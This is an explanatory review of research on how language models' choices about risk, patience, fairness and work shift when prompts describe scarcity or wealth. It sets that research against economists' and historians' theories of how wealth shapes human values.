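# Measured economic preferences of language models under simulated scarcity and wealth

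## Economic eras, human values and what it means to measure a model's preferences

Economists measure preferences with small standard tasks. A person chooses between a sure payment and a lottery ticket, between some money today and more money next month, between keeping a sum and sharing it with a stranger, or between an hour of paid work and an hour off. Economists use the pattern of choices in these elicitation tasks to measure the person's attitude to risk, patience, fairness or work. Researchers now give the same tasks to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from very large amounts of text how to continue any text they receive. Researchers say a model has a preference when it regularly leans one way in a task with no correct answer, whether or not it has feelings.

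People's preferences may depend on how well off they are. Several scholars argue that whole societies change their values as they grow richer or change how they make their living, and the main versions of this idea are called era theories below. Language models learned from human writing, so their choices could also shift when a researcher tells them they are rich or poor. Whether an experiment can find such a parallel depends on what these scholars claim about people, where they disagree more than short summaries suggest, and on what exactly changes when a researcher types "you are poor".

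### Why wealth might change values

Robin Hanson's *Two Types of People* (2010) sorted many attitudes into two clusters, which he traced to foragers (hunter-gatherers) and farmers. In his account, foragers work fewer hours at more varied and mentally demanding jobs. They care less for possessions, spend more time on music and story-telling, dislike domination and material inequality, and want everyone to have a voice in group decisions. Farmers work longer hours at duller jobs. They have more self-control, prepare for war, famine and disease, keep stricter rules, and accept authority, including hereditary rank. Hanson claims that people adopted farmer values because farming required them, and that since the industrial revolution they have been drifting back to forager values, which feel more natural. He wrote that people live like farmers when poor but "prefer to buy a forager lifestyle when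 rich".

He allowed one large exception for school and work, where rich people still put up with ranking and domination because industry can't produce its wealth without them. A rich subject who obeys a boss is therefore not evidence against the theory, which makes it harder to test with questions about jobs.

Hanson argues in *Fear Made Farmers* (2010) that wealth matters because it reduces fear. In his account, farming required behaviour that foragers found difficult, and people kept to it because they feared angry gods or expulsion by their neighbours. These threats are most powerful for people who already live close to death, so as farmers grew richer, their fear faded and the older forager inclinations returned. Hanson drew on psychological experiments from terror management theory, in which people hold more tightly to their culture's norms after being reminded that they will die.

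In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), the historian and archaeologist Ian Morris argues that the way a society gets its energy shapes its values, which he sums up as "each age gets the thought it needs". Foragers, who live off wild plants and animals, tend to value equality and tolerate violence. Farmers value hierarchy and tolerate violence less. Users of coal, oil and gas value most kinds of equality and tolerate very little violence. Morris attributes these differences to competition between societies. Farming needs a large workforce and a division of labour, so farming communities that accepted rank did better than those that resisted it, and their values spread.

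In *Prosperity in the Very Long Run*, Morris (2022) cites the geoscientist Earl Cook's estimates that daily energy use per person rose from about 2,000 kilocalories in the early human species *Homo habilis* to 230,000 in North America in the 1970s. Morris's own reconstruction of the last sixteen thousand years gives figures close to Cook's.

Hanson and Morris agree about farmers and rank but differ on violence and the effects of poverty. In *Forage vs Farm Future* (2010), Hanson expected less war and cruelty as part of the return to forager attitudes, whereas in Morris's scheme foragers are the most violent of the three groups and modern peaceableness is new. Morris's foragers also capture the least energy, yet they value equality highly. In his scheme, equality falls as farming replaces foraging and rises again with fossil fuels, so poorer societies are not generally more hierarchical. Hanson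 accepts this history but adds that, among people living after farming began, wealth weakens an individual's farmer values and poverty strengthens them.

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart's scarcity hypothesis, described in *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* (2008), holds that people give the highest value to their most pressing needs. When food and safety are scarce, people put "materialist" goals such as economic growth and public order first. When they can take survival for granted, they give more weight to "post-materialist" goals such as belonging, esteem and self-expression. Inglehart likened this to diminishing marginal utility, the principle in economics that each extra unit of a good adds less satisfaction than the last.

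He also had survey data, which Hanson and Morris lack for the distant past. Interviewers asked people to choose the most important goals from a list that included both fighting rising prices and protecting freedom of speech. In six West European countries in 1970, materialists outnumbered post-materialists by more than twelve to one among people over 65, while post-materialists were slightly ahead among people under 26. By 2006 post-materialists had a narrow lead in Western Europe as a whole. The gap between countries is even wider, with materialists ahead by 55 to 1 in Pakistan and post-materialists ahead by 5 to 1 in Sweden. But Pakistan and Sweden differ in many ways besides income, so the comparison over time within the same countries is stronger evidence.

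### How quickly values move

A prompt works at once. The speed at which each author expects values to change therefore matters as much as the direction.

Inglehart's socialisation hypothesis holds that people's basic values mostly reflect the conditions of their youth and change little afterwards, so a society's values change mainly as younger generations replace older ones, with a lag of fifteen or twenty years. He attributed these values to a sense of security rather than to income itself, and a welfare state can give that sense to people of modest means. Taken literally, this means that telling a model "you lost your job yesterday" does not test Inglehart's theory, and "you grew up hungry" comes closer. He also expected a recession to push every age group toward materialist answers temporarily, until the economy recovered.

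Duch and Taylor (1993), in *Postmaterialism and the Economic Condition*, disputed the claim that economic conditions in youth shape these values. They analysed surveys from eight West European countries between 1973 and 1984, and one from the European part of the Soviet Union, accounting for the state of the economy both when each respondent was growing up and at the time of the interview. Early conditions had no significant effect on the answers, while education and present conditions explained far more. Duch and Taylor also noted that surveys had found many post-materialists in Eastern Europe, despite decades of hardship there. Inglehart had replied that communist governments provided a kind of security through secure jobs, low rents and cheap food. Duch and Taylor objected that this makes the theory impossible to refute, since some source of security can always be found after the fact.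 If present conditions drive the answers, a description of present conditions is the right thing to vary in experiments with prompts.

Hanson also described a fast mechanism later, in *Forager v Farmer, Elaborated* (2017). In his account, a forager band settles its affairs by open talk while life is safe. When famine, a hostile neighbour or a would-be tyrant threatens the band, its members fall back on their own strength, resources and allies, demand more conformity and suspect one another of disloyalty. They switch back when things improve, some sooner than others. Because this claim is about changes over weeks or months rather than centuries, a simulation in which food runs short can in principle test it.

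Morris's theory covers millennia, but he also describes a single trip on which his own values seemed to change. As a graduate student he went to Kenya determined not to behave like a colonial anthropologist with a staff of underpaid locals, but he found that he could not manage alone and hired local women to fetch water and cook. He took this as a case of a farming society imposing farming values. Pitetti (2017), in *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, a critical review of the book, argues that Kenya and England belong to one fossil-fuel economy and that Morris already lived off the labour of poorer people at home, where he could not see it. On this reading, the new surroundings changed his conduct but not his values. Similarly, a model that chooses differently when its circumstances change may still have the same preferences.

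### How well the history holds up

Hanson's theory requires that humans started out equal, which is now disputed. According to The Conversation, the picture of early humans as small, mobile, egalitarian bands goes back to a 1966 conference called Man the Hunter. Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, reviewed findings from 34 regions of the world. They concluded that people without agriculture often lived in larger, more settled and more unequal groups than this, and proposed that early societies had diverse histories. Wengrow and Graeber, in *Farewell to the ‘childhood of man’*, suggest that hunter-gatherers of the last Ice Age moved deliberately between hierarchy and equality, perhaps with the seasons. If either view is right, there was no single set of forager values for rich people to return to. Hanson's two clusters could still describe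 a real difference between rich and poor people today, but his explanation based on human nature would lose its support.

The blogger Razib Khan (2010), in *Farmers, foragers, and us*, replied to Hanson within the same month. He was somewhat sympathetic, as he too regards modern individualism as partly a throwback to small-scale societies, but he called Hanson's method relatively "thin" because it reasons down from a few general truths instead of building up from cases. His most useful objection is that the marked change in work discipline came when peasants became factory workers. Peasants may have had little to do for much of the year, and may have been too poorly fed for long bouts of hard labour. If so, long hours at dull tasks are more typical of early industry than of farming, and a prompt that describes a medieval village is a poor way to elicit a strong work ethic. Khan added that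 in much of the world only elites lived by the strict norms now called traditional.

Critics of Morris make a similar complaint about coarse categories. The classicist Richard Seaford, whose response appears in Morris's book, held that classical Athens does not fit the farming type, and Pitetti agrees that the types hide more than they reveal. Morris replies that all scholarship simplifies and the only question is how much. Ranalli (2016), in *Fueling Value Change*, accepts the simplification but thinks Morris picked the wrong variable. Trading cities such as Athens and Venice held fairly modern values long before coal, which Ranalli attributes to the way merchants organise a society, because trade rewards initiative and lets people rise socially. He also notes that Morris leaves out herding peoples, whose warriors became the ruling class over farmers in much of Eurasia. Some critics also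 object to the measurement of energy. Morris reports that David Graeber and David Wengrow dismissed attempts to measure ancient incomes or inequality as "a bit silly".

Long before anyone surveyed a language model, the answer options in Inglehart's questionnaire had affected his well-known measure of values. Duch and Taylor describe an analysis in which Clarke and Dutt found that people gave more post-materialist answers when unemployment rose, the reverse of what Inglehart's theory implies. The short version of the survey includes an item about rising prices but none about jobs, so a person who worries about unemployment has no materialist answer that fits. Abramson and Inglehart published a rebuttal that Duch and Taylor call convincing, although the unexpected relationship remained in some countries.

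Hanson returned to his theory in *Staying Like Foragers* (2026), asking three language models to list 100 cultural changes in the West for each of four periods and then classify each change as a move toward forager styles, a move toward farmer styles, or hard to classify. Averaged over the three models, 89% of the classifiable changes between 1926 and 2026 were toward forager styles. The shares were 59% and 65% for the two centuries before that, and 37% for 1400 to 1726. A shift sometime after 1726 fits Hanson's theory, which dates the return to forager values from the industrial revolution. But the same models both chose and classified the changes, and their training data probably included a good deal about foragers, farmers and modern values, perhaps including Hanson's own posts. Historians who did not know the hypothesis would make better judges. Hanson now thinks wealth only partly explains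 the changes of the past century, and adds better education and wider connections between people as causes.

None of this tests the models' own preferences, because the three models only gave their judgments about human history. A historian can accurately report that medieval peasants accepted rank without wanting it in his own life. Similarly, a model's rating of the spread of welfare states as "toward forager" doesn't show how it would split money. To learn what a model prefers, researchers have to give it choices, such as how to divide a sum of money.

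### What the theories predict for four preferences

Two other bodies of work also imply that poor and rich people choose differently, and they need no eras to do it.

Standard economics assumes that tastes stay fixed while circumstances vary. Suppose a person's satisfaction grows with the logarithm of total wealth, a common assumption under which each extra dollar adds less satisfaction. Someone offers a coin flip that wins $110 or loses $100. A person with wealth W expects to gain satisfaction by accepting only if (W + 110)(W − 100) > W², or W > $1,100. So a person with $1,000 refuses and a person with $2,000 accepts, although their tastes are identical. An economist would attribute the different answers to wealth, while an era theorist who saw only the answers might conclude that the richer person held bolder values.

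Similar reasoning applies to patience. Economists summarise patience with a discount factor, the fraction of its face value that a reward is worth now if it arrives one period later. If $90 today is worth as much to someone as $100 in a year, their yearly discount factor is 0.9. Someone who is short of money this month but expects wages next month has good reason to take money early and will look impatient, while someone who expects to be equally poor in both months lacks that reason. On work, standard theory predicts that people with more unearned wealth will work less. On fairness, a purely selfish person gives nothing away at any level of wealth, so economists who want to account for sharing add inequality aversion, a willingness to give up money to make an outcome more equal.

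In their 2013 book *Scarcity*, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir argued that having too little of something makes people concentrate on the shortage, neglect other things and borrow against the future on bad terms. The strain also leaves them less mental capacity for everything else, and it eases when they have some slack in their budget. Mullainathan and Shafir's theory is about how poor people think, and they do not claim that poor people hold different values.

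The table compares these positions. "Stated" means that the author or school explicitly makes the claim about people. "Inferred" means that the prediction follows plausibly from the theory, though its authors did not make it.

| | Risk | Patience | Fairness | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Inferred: the poor play safe, since farmers prepare for disaster; the rich take more chances | Inferred: the poor wait longer, since farmers have more self-control; the rich wait less | Stated: the poor accept inequality; the rich push for sharing | Stated: the poor work longer at duller jobs; the rich take more leisure |
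| Morris | No prediction | No prediction | Stated for ways of life only: foragers and fossil-fuel users favour equality, farmers accept rank | No prediction |
| Inglehart | Inferred: the insecure choose safety first; the secure care less about it | No prediction | Inferred, and weakly: the insecure hold on to money; the secure give it up more easily | Inferred: the insecure look for pay; the secure want interest and a say in the job |
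| Standard economics | Stated: the poor refuse more gambles of a given size; the rich accept more | Stated: a passing shortage favours money now; lasting poverty alone changes nothing | Stated for selfish choosers: they give nothing, poor or rich. Inferred for others: the rich give more | Stated: unearned wealth reduces hours |
| Psychology of scarcity | No clear prediction | Stated: the poor borrow from the future; slack relieves this | No prediction | Stated: the poor concentrate on the urgent task. No prediction about hours |

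The theories differ most clearly in their predictions about patience. If poverty brings out farmer values, a poor chooser should wait for the larger reward, whereas the psychology of scarcity predicts that the same chooser will take the smaller, earlier one. Standard economics could predict either choice, depending on whether the shortage will pass. The entry for Hanson is a stretch, because the self-control he had in mind is the kind that keeps people to social rules, and someone can be faithful, polite and industrious without saving any money.

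Hanson and the textbook both expect a richer chooser to take more time off, so a model's choices about work hardly help to tell the accounts apart. Its choices about risk are nearly as uninformative, because every prediction in the risk column points the same way. Morris makes no claim about risk, although Ranalli, in reviewing him, describes farmers as risk-averse and aristocrats as risk-seeking, which is a contrast between classes within a single era. Morris chose to write only about hierarchy, equality and violence. He suspected that other values would follow similar patterns, and said that one way to refute him would be to show that they don't.

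Experimenters can compare predictions about fairness in two equally hungry communities, a foraging band and a farming village. Morris expects more equal sharing in the band, while a theory based only on wealth predicts no difference. Hanson's 2017 account implies that a famine severe enough to frighten the band would weaken its habit of making decisions together, so hunger and the foraging way of life would have opposite effects.

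Only Hanson has applied an era theory to artificial minds. In *Forage vs Farm Future* he considered "ems", hypothetical computer copies of particular human brains, and thought that their low incomes might help farmer-style norms, enforced by fear, to take hold again. An em would inherit fear from the brain it copies, but a language model inherits descriptions of fear, and experiments are needed to test whether those are enough to affect its choices.

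### What a researcher measures in a model

A language model receives a prompt: all the text in front of it when it begins to answer, including the task, any description of its circumstances and any standing instructions from the developer. It then produces its answer in small pieces called tokens, each a word or a fragment of a word. For every token that could come next it computes a score, the logit. A simple formula turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has logit zᵢ, its probability is

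pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens and T is a setting called temperature. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step known as sampling, and repeats the process for the next.

A low sampling temperature can make a weak preference look strong. Suppose a model has to answer "A" for a sure payment or "B" for a lottery, and the logits are 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 it answers A about 73% of the time, and at 0.5 about 88%. As the temperature approaches zero it answers A every time, so a hundred runs produce a hundred choices of the sure payment from a model that only moderately prefers it. Those runs are repeated draws from one model, so they provide little evidence about models in general. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. In these models the randomness enters earlier, during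 the reasoning, and two runs can diverge long before either reaches a choice.

The leaning has more than one source. A model first learns to predict text of every kind, from which it can pick up how misers and spendthrifts talk. In post-training, the developer trains it further, on examples and on ratings of its answers, until it behaves like an assistant with a particular manner and values. An assistant that recommends prudent saving or an even split may do so because of the people who wrote and rated the examples. Researchers can tell which stage produced a preference if they can compare the model before and after post-training, but those who see only the finished model have to guess.

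The prompt can also assign a persona, a character for the model to play, such as a poor textile worker. The model's choices may then reflect its estimate of what such a worker would do, so role-play could explain any shift in choices that might otherwise be attributed to another cause. Even "You are poor" partly assigns a persona, and while a sentence that only reports an account balance of $40 does so less, the model could still be role-playing.

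Economists prefer choices to declarations because people can say they want something without giving anything up for it. The idea of revealed preference, which the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938, is to infer what people want from what they pick when they could have had something else. The inference requires consistency. Someone who picks an apple over a pear, and next time picks the pear from the same bowl, has revealed very little. The idea is hard to apply to language models for two reasons. In most studies, they make choices about imaginary money that no one pays out, so their answers fall somewhere between choices and declarations. They are also prone to framing effects, meaning that their choices change with the wording, the order of the options or the answer format even when the options themselves stay the same. Clarke and Dutt's problem with the missing answer about jobs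 arose among humans, who can at least draw on their own lives when they answer, whereas a model has only the prompt and its training.

Poverty can enter such a prompt in several ways. In the coin flip that wins $110 or loses $100, those sums are the stakes, the money at issue in the task. A line such as "you have $1,000 in savings" sets the background wealth, which is what the chooser owns apart from the task. "The harvest has failed and the shops are empty" describes the depicted conditions, the scarcity or abundance of the world in the prompt. The three can vary independently. For example, a prompt can offer a million-dollar bet to a beggar in a prosperous city.

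Standard economics makes definite predictions about the effects of stakes and background wealth, but it makes predictions about depicted conditions only where they alter prices, income or prospects. Morris's theory concerns how a whole society lives, which a savings figure does not convey. Inglehart's theory concerns security, especially in youth, so a fair test would give two characters the same savings and the same bet but describe only one as having grown up hungry. Hanson's theory covers both personal wealth and the dangers of the surrounding world, so an experiment that changes both together cannot show which one affected the model.

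## Measuring attitudes to risk

A coin flip that pays $20 or nothing has an expected value of $10, which is its average payout. A risk-neutral chooser considers only expected value and will trade the flip for any sure sum above $10. A risk-averse chooser will accept less, perhaps $8, and a risk-loving one will require more than $10. The sure sum that someone finds exactly as good as the gamble is their certainty equivalent.

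Economists often reduce the attitude to one number, r, in the formula

U(x) = x^(1 − r) / (1 − r),

where x is an amount of money and U is the satisfaction it brings. An r of zero means risk neutrality, a positive r means risk aversion, and a negative r means a love of risk. At r = 1 the formula breaks down and the logarithm takes its place, so the chooser with $1,000 who refused the $110 coin flip had an r of 1.

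Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, gave five risk tasks to 50 language models and asked every question 100 times. The models, all available by January 2025, ranged from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to free ones small enough to run on a single graphics card.

### Five tasks and how they fail

The simplest task is a direct question. Ouyang and colleagues described the three attitudes, shuffled their order and asked each model which one fitted it best. The answer shows how a model describes itself, which it may have learned in post-training. Some models also refuse to answer. Mistral 7B, a small open model, refused 11 times in 100.

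Direct questions can also draw out stereotypes. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, asked two small open models to label 400 invented investors. Llama 3 8B called 94.5% of the women risk-averse but only 24.5% of the men, and OLMo 2 7B gave similar answers. When the models role-played the same investors and divided money between stocks and bonds, the men still took somewhat more risk. When they compared gambles with sure sums, this difference disappeared.

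In the second task, the model rates its willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. The task is quick, but the scale has no units, so nobody can convert a 7 into a certainty equivalent. The ratings can also contradict the answers to the direct question. Zephyr 7B's average rating was 8.11, the highest of the 50 models, although 99% of its answers to the direct question described it as risk-averse.

In the third task, devised by the economists Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters, a model receives $10 and decides how much of it to bet. It has a 67% chance of losing the bet and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the amount. Each dollar bet gains 0.33 × $2.50 − 0.67 × $1, or 15.5 cents, on average. Risk-neutral and risk-loving choosers both bet all $10, so their bets don't distinguish them. A chooser with logarithmic utility and no other money bets only 62 cents.

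Answers to this task depend on arithmetic and on how one ambiguous phrase is read. If winnings of "two and a half times" the bet include the returned bet, each dollar bet loses 17.5 cents on average, and a risk-neutral chooser bets nothing. OpenAI's o1-preview bet $4.10 on average with a standard deviation of $4.85, which is close to the largest spread possible for that average, so nearly all its answers must have been $0 or $10. A model that calculated correctly but switched between the two readings would produce this pattern, and its average bet would look like moderate caution.

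The fourth task is a menu by Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman. The model picks one of six options, each of which pays a low or a high amount with equal probability. A chooser with logarithmic utility picks the option with the highest average logarithm of the payoff, which is also the option with the highest √(low × high).

| Option | Low | High | Expected value | √(low × high) | Values of r that favour it |
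|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28.0 | above 3.46 |
| B | 24 | 36 | 30 | 29.4 | 1.16 to 3.46 |
| C | 20 | 44 | 32 | 29.7 | 0.71 to 1.16 |
| D | 16 | 52 | 34 | 28.8 | 0.50 to 0.71 |
| E | 12 | 60 | 36 | 26.8 | 0 to 0.50 |
| F | 2 | 70 | 36 | 11.8 | below 0 |

The logarithmic chooser takes C. A risk-neutral one is indifferent between E and F, which have the same expected value, and a risk lover takes F for its wider spread. The menu separates neutrality from a love of risk better than the betting task does, but only partly, because a choice of F fits either attitude. The prompt prints the expected values, so the model has little to calculate. But the options run from safest to riskiest in alphabetical order, so a model that merely favours the first or last letter will appear to have a strong attitude to risk. ChatGLM 6B chose A all 100 times, yet it put 74% of its money into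 stocks in the next task. Gemma 7B always chose F but bet less than a third of its $10 in the third task.

In the fifth task the model divides $100 between a stock fund, which returns 9.08% a year on average with a standard deviation of 17.93%, and a Treasury bond, which returns 4.25% with very little variation. It answers from 0 (no stocks) to 10 (all stocks). By a standard approximation, the best share in stocks is the extra return divided by r times the variance:

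share = 0.0483 / (r × 0.0321) ≈ 1.5 / r.

A chooser with logarithmic utility would put everything into stocks, and a score of 6 implies an r of 2.5. This is the most realistic of the five tasks, so it is also the easiest to answer by drawing on training data. That data includes a great deal of financial advice, and 37 of the 50 models had average scores between 5 and 7.5, which many advisers might also give.

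Ouyang and colleagues conclude that each model has a stable "risk persona". They found that a model's answers to the direct question helped predict its choices in the other four tasks, in the expected direction. The estimated degree of risk aversion is much less consistent across tasks. GPT-4o called itself risk-neutral in 99% of its answers, but it bet $3.39 of its $10, which corresponds to an r of about 0.2. Its average choice on the menu fell between B and C, which implies an r near 1.2, and its 6.7 in stocks implies 2.2. These conversions are rough, but estimates that differ tenfold between tasks do not yet measure a trait. Individual rows of the paper's results may also be unreliable, since two Llama models of different sizes have identical averages and standard deviations in three tasks, which looks like a copying error.

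### Larger stakes are not greater wealth

Ouyang and colleagues repeated the last three tasks with sums 10 and 100 times as large and compared how the models ranked from most to least cautious. They report R-squared, the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for. Compared with the original ranking, R-squared was 0.73 at 10 times the stakes and 0.95 at 100 times in the stock-and-bond task, 0.46 and 0.51 in the betting task, and 0.64 and 0.45 on the menu. The rankings held well in the first task and moderately in the other two. In two of the three tasks, the rankings matched the originals better at 100 times the stakes than at 10 times, which suggests noise rather than a steady effect of stakes. A high R-squared does not mean that stakes have no effect, because every model could become more cautious without changing the ranking.

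In theory, raising the stakes has the opposite effect to making a chooser richer, so it can't be used to test the effect of wealth. Suppose the amounts on the menu are in dollars. A logarithmic chooser who considers only the payoffs prefers C, but one who also counts $100 in savings prefers E. If the payoffs then grow tenfold while the savings stay at $100, C is the best option again. For any chooser who follows the formula for U, multiplying the payoffs by ten has the same effect as dividing all other wealth by ten, so a researcher who offers a model $1,000 instead of $10 has, if anything, made it poorer relative to the stakes.

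More recent models do respond to stakes. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered six models a choice between a sure sum and a gamble with equal chances of paying half or one and a half times a set amount, which they raised from $10 to $10 million. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5% of the expected value for certainty at $10 and about 15% at $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 10% to 24%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 0% to 8%. The other two, both smaller open models, stayed close to risk-neutral at every amount.

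Standard theory predicts that someone whose wealth is fixed will be more cautious at higher stakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers at both the lowest and highest stakes are consistent with logarithmic utility and about $6 million in other wealth. Opus 5 fits less well, because someone with logarithmic utility who gives up 5% at $10 must own only about $15. Mikaelson and colleagues offer two other explanations. The models may have picked up the pattern from human text, since people in experiments with real money also grow more cautious as stakes rise, or post-training may teach more caution when more is at stake. No one has yet distinguished between these explanations.

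### Caution, arithmetic and post-training

Apart from the effect of stakes, newer models are mostly close to risk-neutral. Mikaelson and colleagues had OpenAI's models choose between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount, which ranged from 5 to 15 tokens. The certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The sure amounts rose in whole tokens, so a model that gambles when offered 9 but takes a sure 10 has a certainty equivalent of about 9.5, which counts as neutral.

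Newer models are probably closer to risk neutrality because they calculate the expected value and follow it. Older models also came closer when they saw all the options together or explained their reasoning first, both of which make the calculation easier. Some of the caution that researchers measured in earlier models may therefore have been due to poor arithmetic. This doubt applies especially to the results of Ouyang and colleagues, who told models to reply with only a number or a letter because they feared that written reasoning would alter the preference.

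Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, found a similar divide among 20 models. Models trained in mathematical reasoning chose almost as if calculating expected payoffs, with correlations between 0.86 and 1 for the leading ones. Conversational models had correlations below 0.5, and their choices changed with the order of the options. The divide also appeared between versions of the same open model with and without mathematical training, which makes that training a more plausible cause than size or developer.

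Opus 5 is the main exception to the trend. In one scenario, it managed a teachers' pension fund and chose between a sure return and an even chance of a 12% or 2% return. It calculated that the gamble had the higher average return but took the sure one, arguing that a shortfall would harm retirees who could not recover from it. This choice may not reflect risk aversion, since the model considered consequences that the percentages left out. Opus 5 also valued the 20-token gamble at 9.1 when the tokens were its own and at 8.0 when they were a person's, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answers for both.

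Ouyang and colleagues traced models' caution to the part of post-training that makes them ethical. They fine-tuned five models on 178 pairs of good and bad answers meant to teach harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty. A 10% rise in a model's score on ethical questions went with a fall of 2 to 8% in its risk appetite, depending on the task. In the betting task, this meant betting about 81 cents less out of $10.

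Mistral 7B, which had the lowest scores at the start, changed the most. After training on all three qualities, it called itself risk-averse every time. Its average bet fell from $5.65 to $1.05. At higher stakes, it fell to zero. Its average choice on the menu, initially between D and E, fell to B, and its score for stocks fell from 5.8 to 3.5. When Ouyang and colleagues used the models to predict companies' investment from their earnings calls, the original Mistral predicted increases, while the fully trained version predicted almost no change.

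The experiment is stronger evidence than the loose correlation between safety rankings and caution across the 50 models, because it compares each model with itself. But the estimate of 2 to 8% rests on only five changes in ethics score, one per model, even though more than 2,000 answers per task make each model's average precise. The effect also varied with what the training taught. Versions of Mistral trained only on helpfulness or only on honesty put more into stocks than the original.

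The fully trained Mistral may also have lost some of its ability to follow a prompt. It bet nothing and chose B every time even when told to be risk-loving, which Ouyang and colleagues interpret as lasting risk aversion. But the version trained on honesty bet $4.01 when told to be risk-loving and $4.33 when told to be risk-averse, so it was failing to follow the instruction rather than staying cautious. The fully trained version's score on a sentiment-recognition test also fell from 70% to 17%. Fine-tuning another copy on the same amount of unrelated text would show how much of the change came from the ethical content of the training.

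### Gains and losses

In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, rather than by how much money they end up with, as assumed so far. Losses count for more than equal gains, by a factor λ (lambda). In the simplest version, a person accepts the coin flip that wins $110 or loses $100 only if 110 is greater than 100λ. At the classic human estimate of λ, 2.25, the prize would have to exceed $225. The rule doesn't include wealth, so a person this loss-averse refuses the flip whether poor or rich. If a model refuses such a bet while playing a poor character, researchers need to compare its choice when playing a rich one before they can attribute the refusal to poverty.

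Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, estimated λ for nine models that had been through post-training. Each model chose between sure amounts and 50/50 gambles worth between 20 pence and £12, some of which could end in either a gain or a loss. The estimates ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, scattered around 1, the value at which gains and losses count equally. A recent analysis of many human studies gives 1.96. Most of the models took the gamble when its expected value was higher than the sure amount, and took the sure amount when the two were equal.

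The same models gave different results when Marks and Vollberg asked them to rate how each outcome would feel. When the models rated one outcome at a time, eight of the nine responded more strongly to gains than to losses, the reverse of loss aversion. Gemini 3 Flash gave large gains the maximum score but large losses only about half the minimum score. When two of the models rated many outcomes in a single prompt, their ratings were nearly proportional to the amounts of money. The ratings did not reliably predict choices better than the amounts did, so researchers cannot use them as a substitute for choices. The stakes were tiny, however, and the result may not hold for losses large enough to matter.

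Liu and colleagues found even less loss aversion in their two small models. They estimated λ at about 0.5 for Llama 3 8B, so losses counted half as much as gains, and just above 1 for OLMo 2 7B.

Prospect theory also predicts that people take more risks to avoid losses than to secure gains. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, tested this with five models and seven written scenarios. In one, a coach with two minutes left in a championship game picks a safe, a balanced or an all-out strategy, each worth half a point on average. With the game tied, the models chose the safe strategy 89% of the time. With the team 15 points behind, they chose the all-out strategy 86% of the time. The effect was much weaker in most of the other scenarios, and it was reversed in one about changing careers, where the models chose the safe option in 87% of answers about avoiding losses but only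 42% of answers about gains. When Payne gave two of the models the same kind of choice in purely mathematical form, the effect disappeared.

Payne concludes that the bias is embedded in language. The championship scenario is weak evidence for this, because its two versions differ in more than wording. A coach who cares only about winning should play safe when the game is tied, because half a point is enough to win, and gamble when the team trails by 15, because half a point is useless. Ge and colleagues kept the amounts the same and changed only whether they were gains or losses. This framing strongly influenced conversational models but barely affected reasoning models.

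### Comparisons with people

Ge and colleagues also gave their gambles to 360 people in the United States. No leading model's choices closely matched people's choices, and the highest correlation, for Claude Haiku 4.5, was only 0.42. People's choices had almost no correlation with expected payoffs, but Ge and colleagues had picked gambles on which people tend not to follow expected payoffs.

In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) used lottery choices that 1,307 people in four cities had made in earlier surveys. They told GPT-4o and o1-mini each respondent's age, gender, education, income and city, had the models answer as that person, and estimated r from both the people's and the models' choices.

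| City | People | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Hong Kong | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.51 |
| Dhaka | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Nanjing | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

GPT-4o's estimates of people's risk aversion were more than double the real figures everywhere. Song and colleagues' summary describes both GPT-4o and o1-mini as more risk-averse than people, but o1-mini was less risk-averse than people in Hong Kong. When Song and colleagues translated the prompt into Chinese, the respondents' own language, GPT-4o's estimate for Nanjing rose from 0.36 to 0.95, further from the real figure.

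In the first column, the taxi drivers who made up the Dhaka sample were bolder than the richer residents of Hong Kong, but differences in stakes and lottery design, rather than wealth, could explain the gap. Hong Kong's lotteries used the same odds as Sydney's with the payoff numbers multiplied by 100, and Dhaka's had a different structure.

### Wealth and risk-taking in people

Studies that follow the same people as their wealth changes are more informative. In theory, richer people accept more gambles of a given size, but they don't necessarily risk a larger *share* of their wealth. If r stays constant, a household whose savings double will hold twice as much money in stocks, which is the same share as before.

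Markus Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel tested whether changes in wealth alter American households' attitudes to risk in *Do Wealth Fluctuations Generate Time-Varying Risk Aversion?* (2008). They found that the share of liquid savings households kept in risky assets did not respond to changes in wealth, and that households adjusted their portfolios only slowly. Ouyang and colleagues cite the paper as showing that changes in wealth alter how people invest, although its conclusion was closer to the opposite. The evidence suggests that wealth changes how much money people can put at risk but leaves their attitude to risk much the same. A researcher who records only the dollars a "rich" model invests could therefore mistake the effect of a larger budget for a greater willingness to take risks.

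Experience seems to matter more. In *Depression Babies* (2011), Ulrike Malmendier and Nagel found that Americans who had lived through low stock-market returns were less willing to take financial risks and less likely to own stocks. Recent returns had the most influence, but returns from decades earlier still had some. This finding lies between Inglehart's emphasis on youth and Duch and Taylor's emphasis on present conditions. In *Temporal Instability of Risk Preference among the Poor* (2023), Mika Akesaka and colleagues found that poor people's attitudes to risk can shift even within a month, around paydays.

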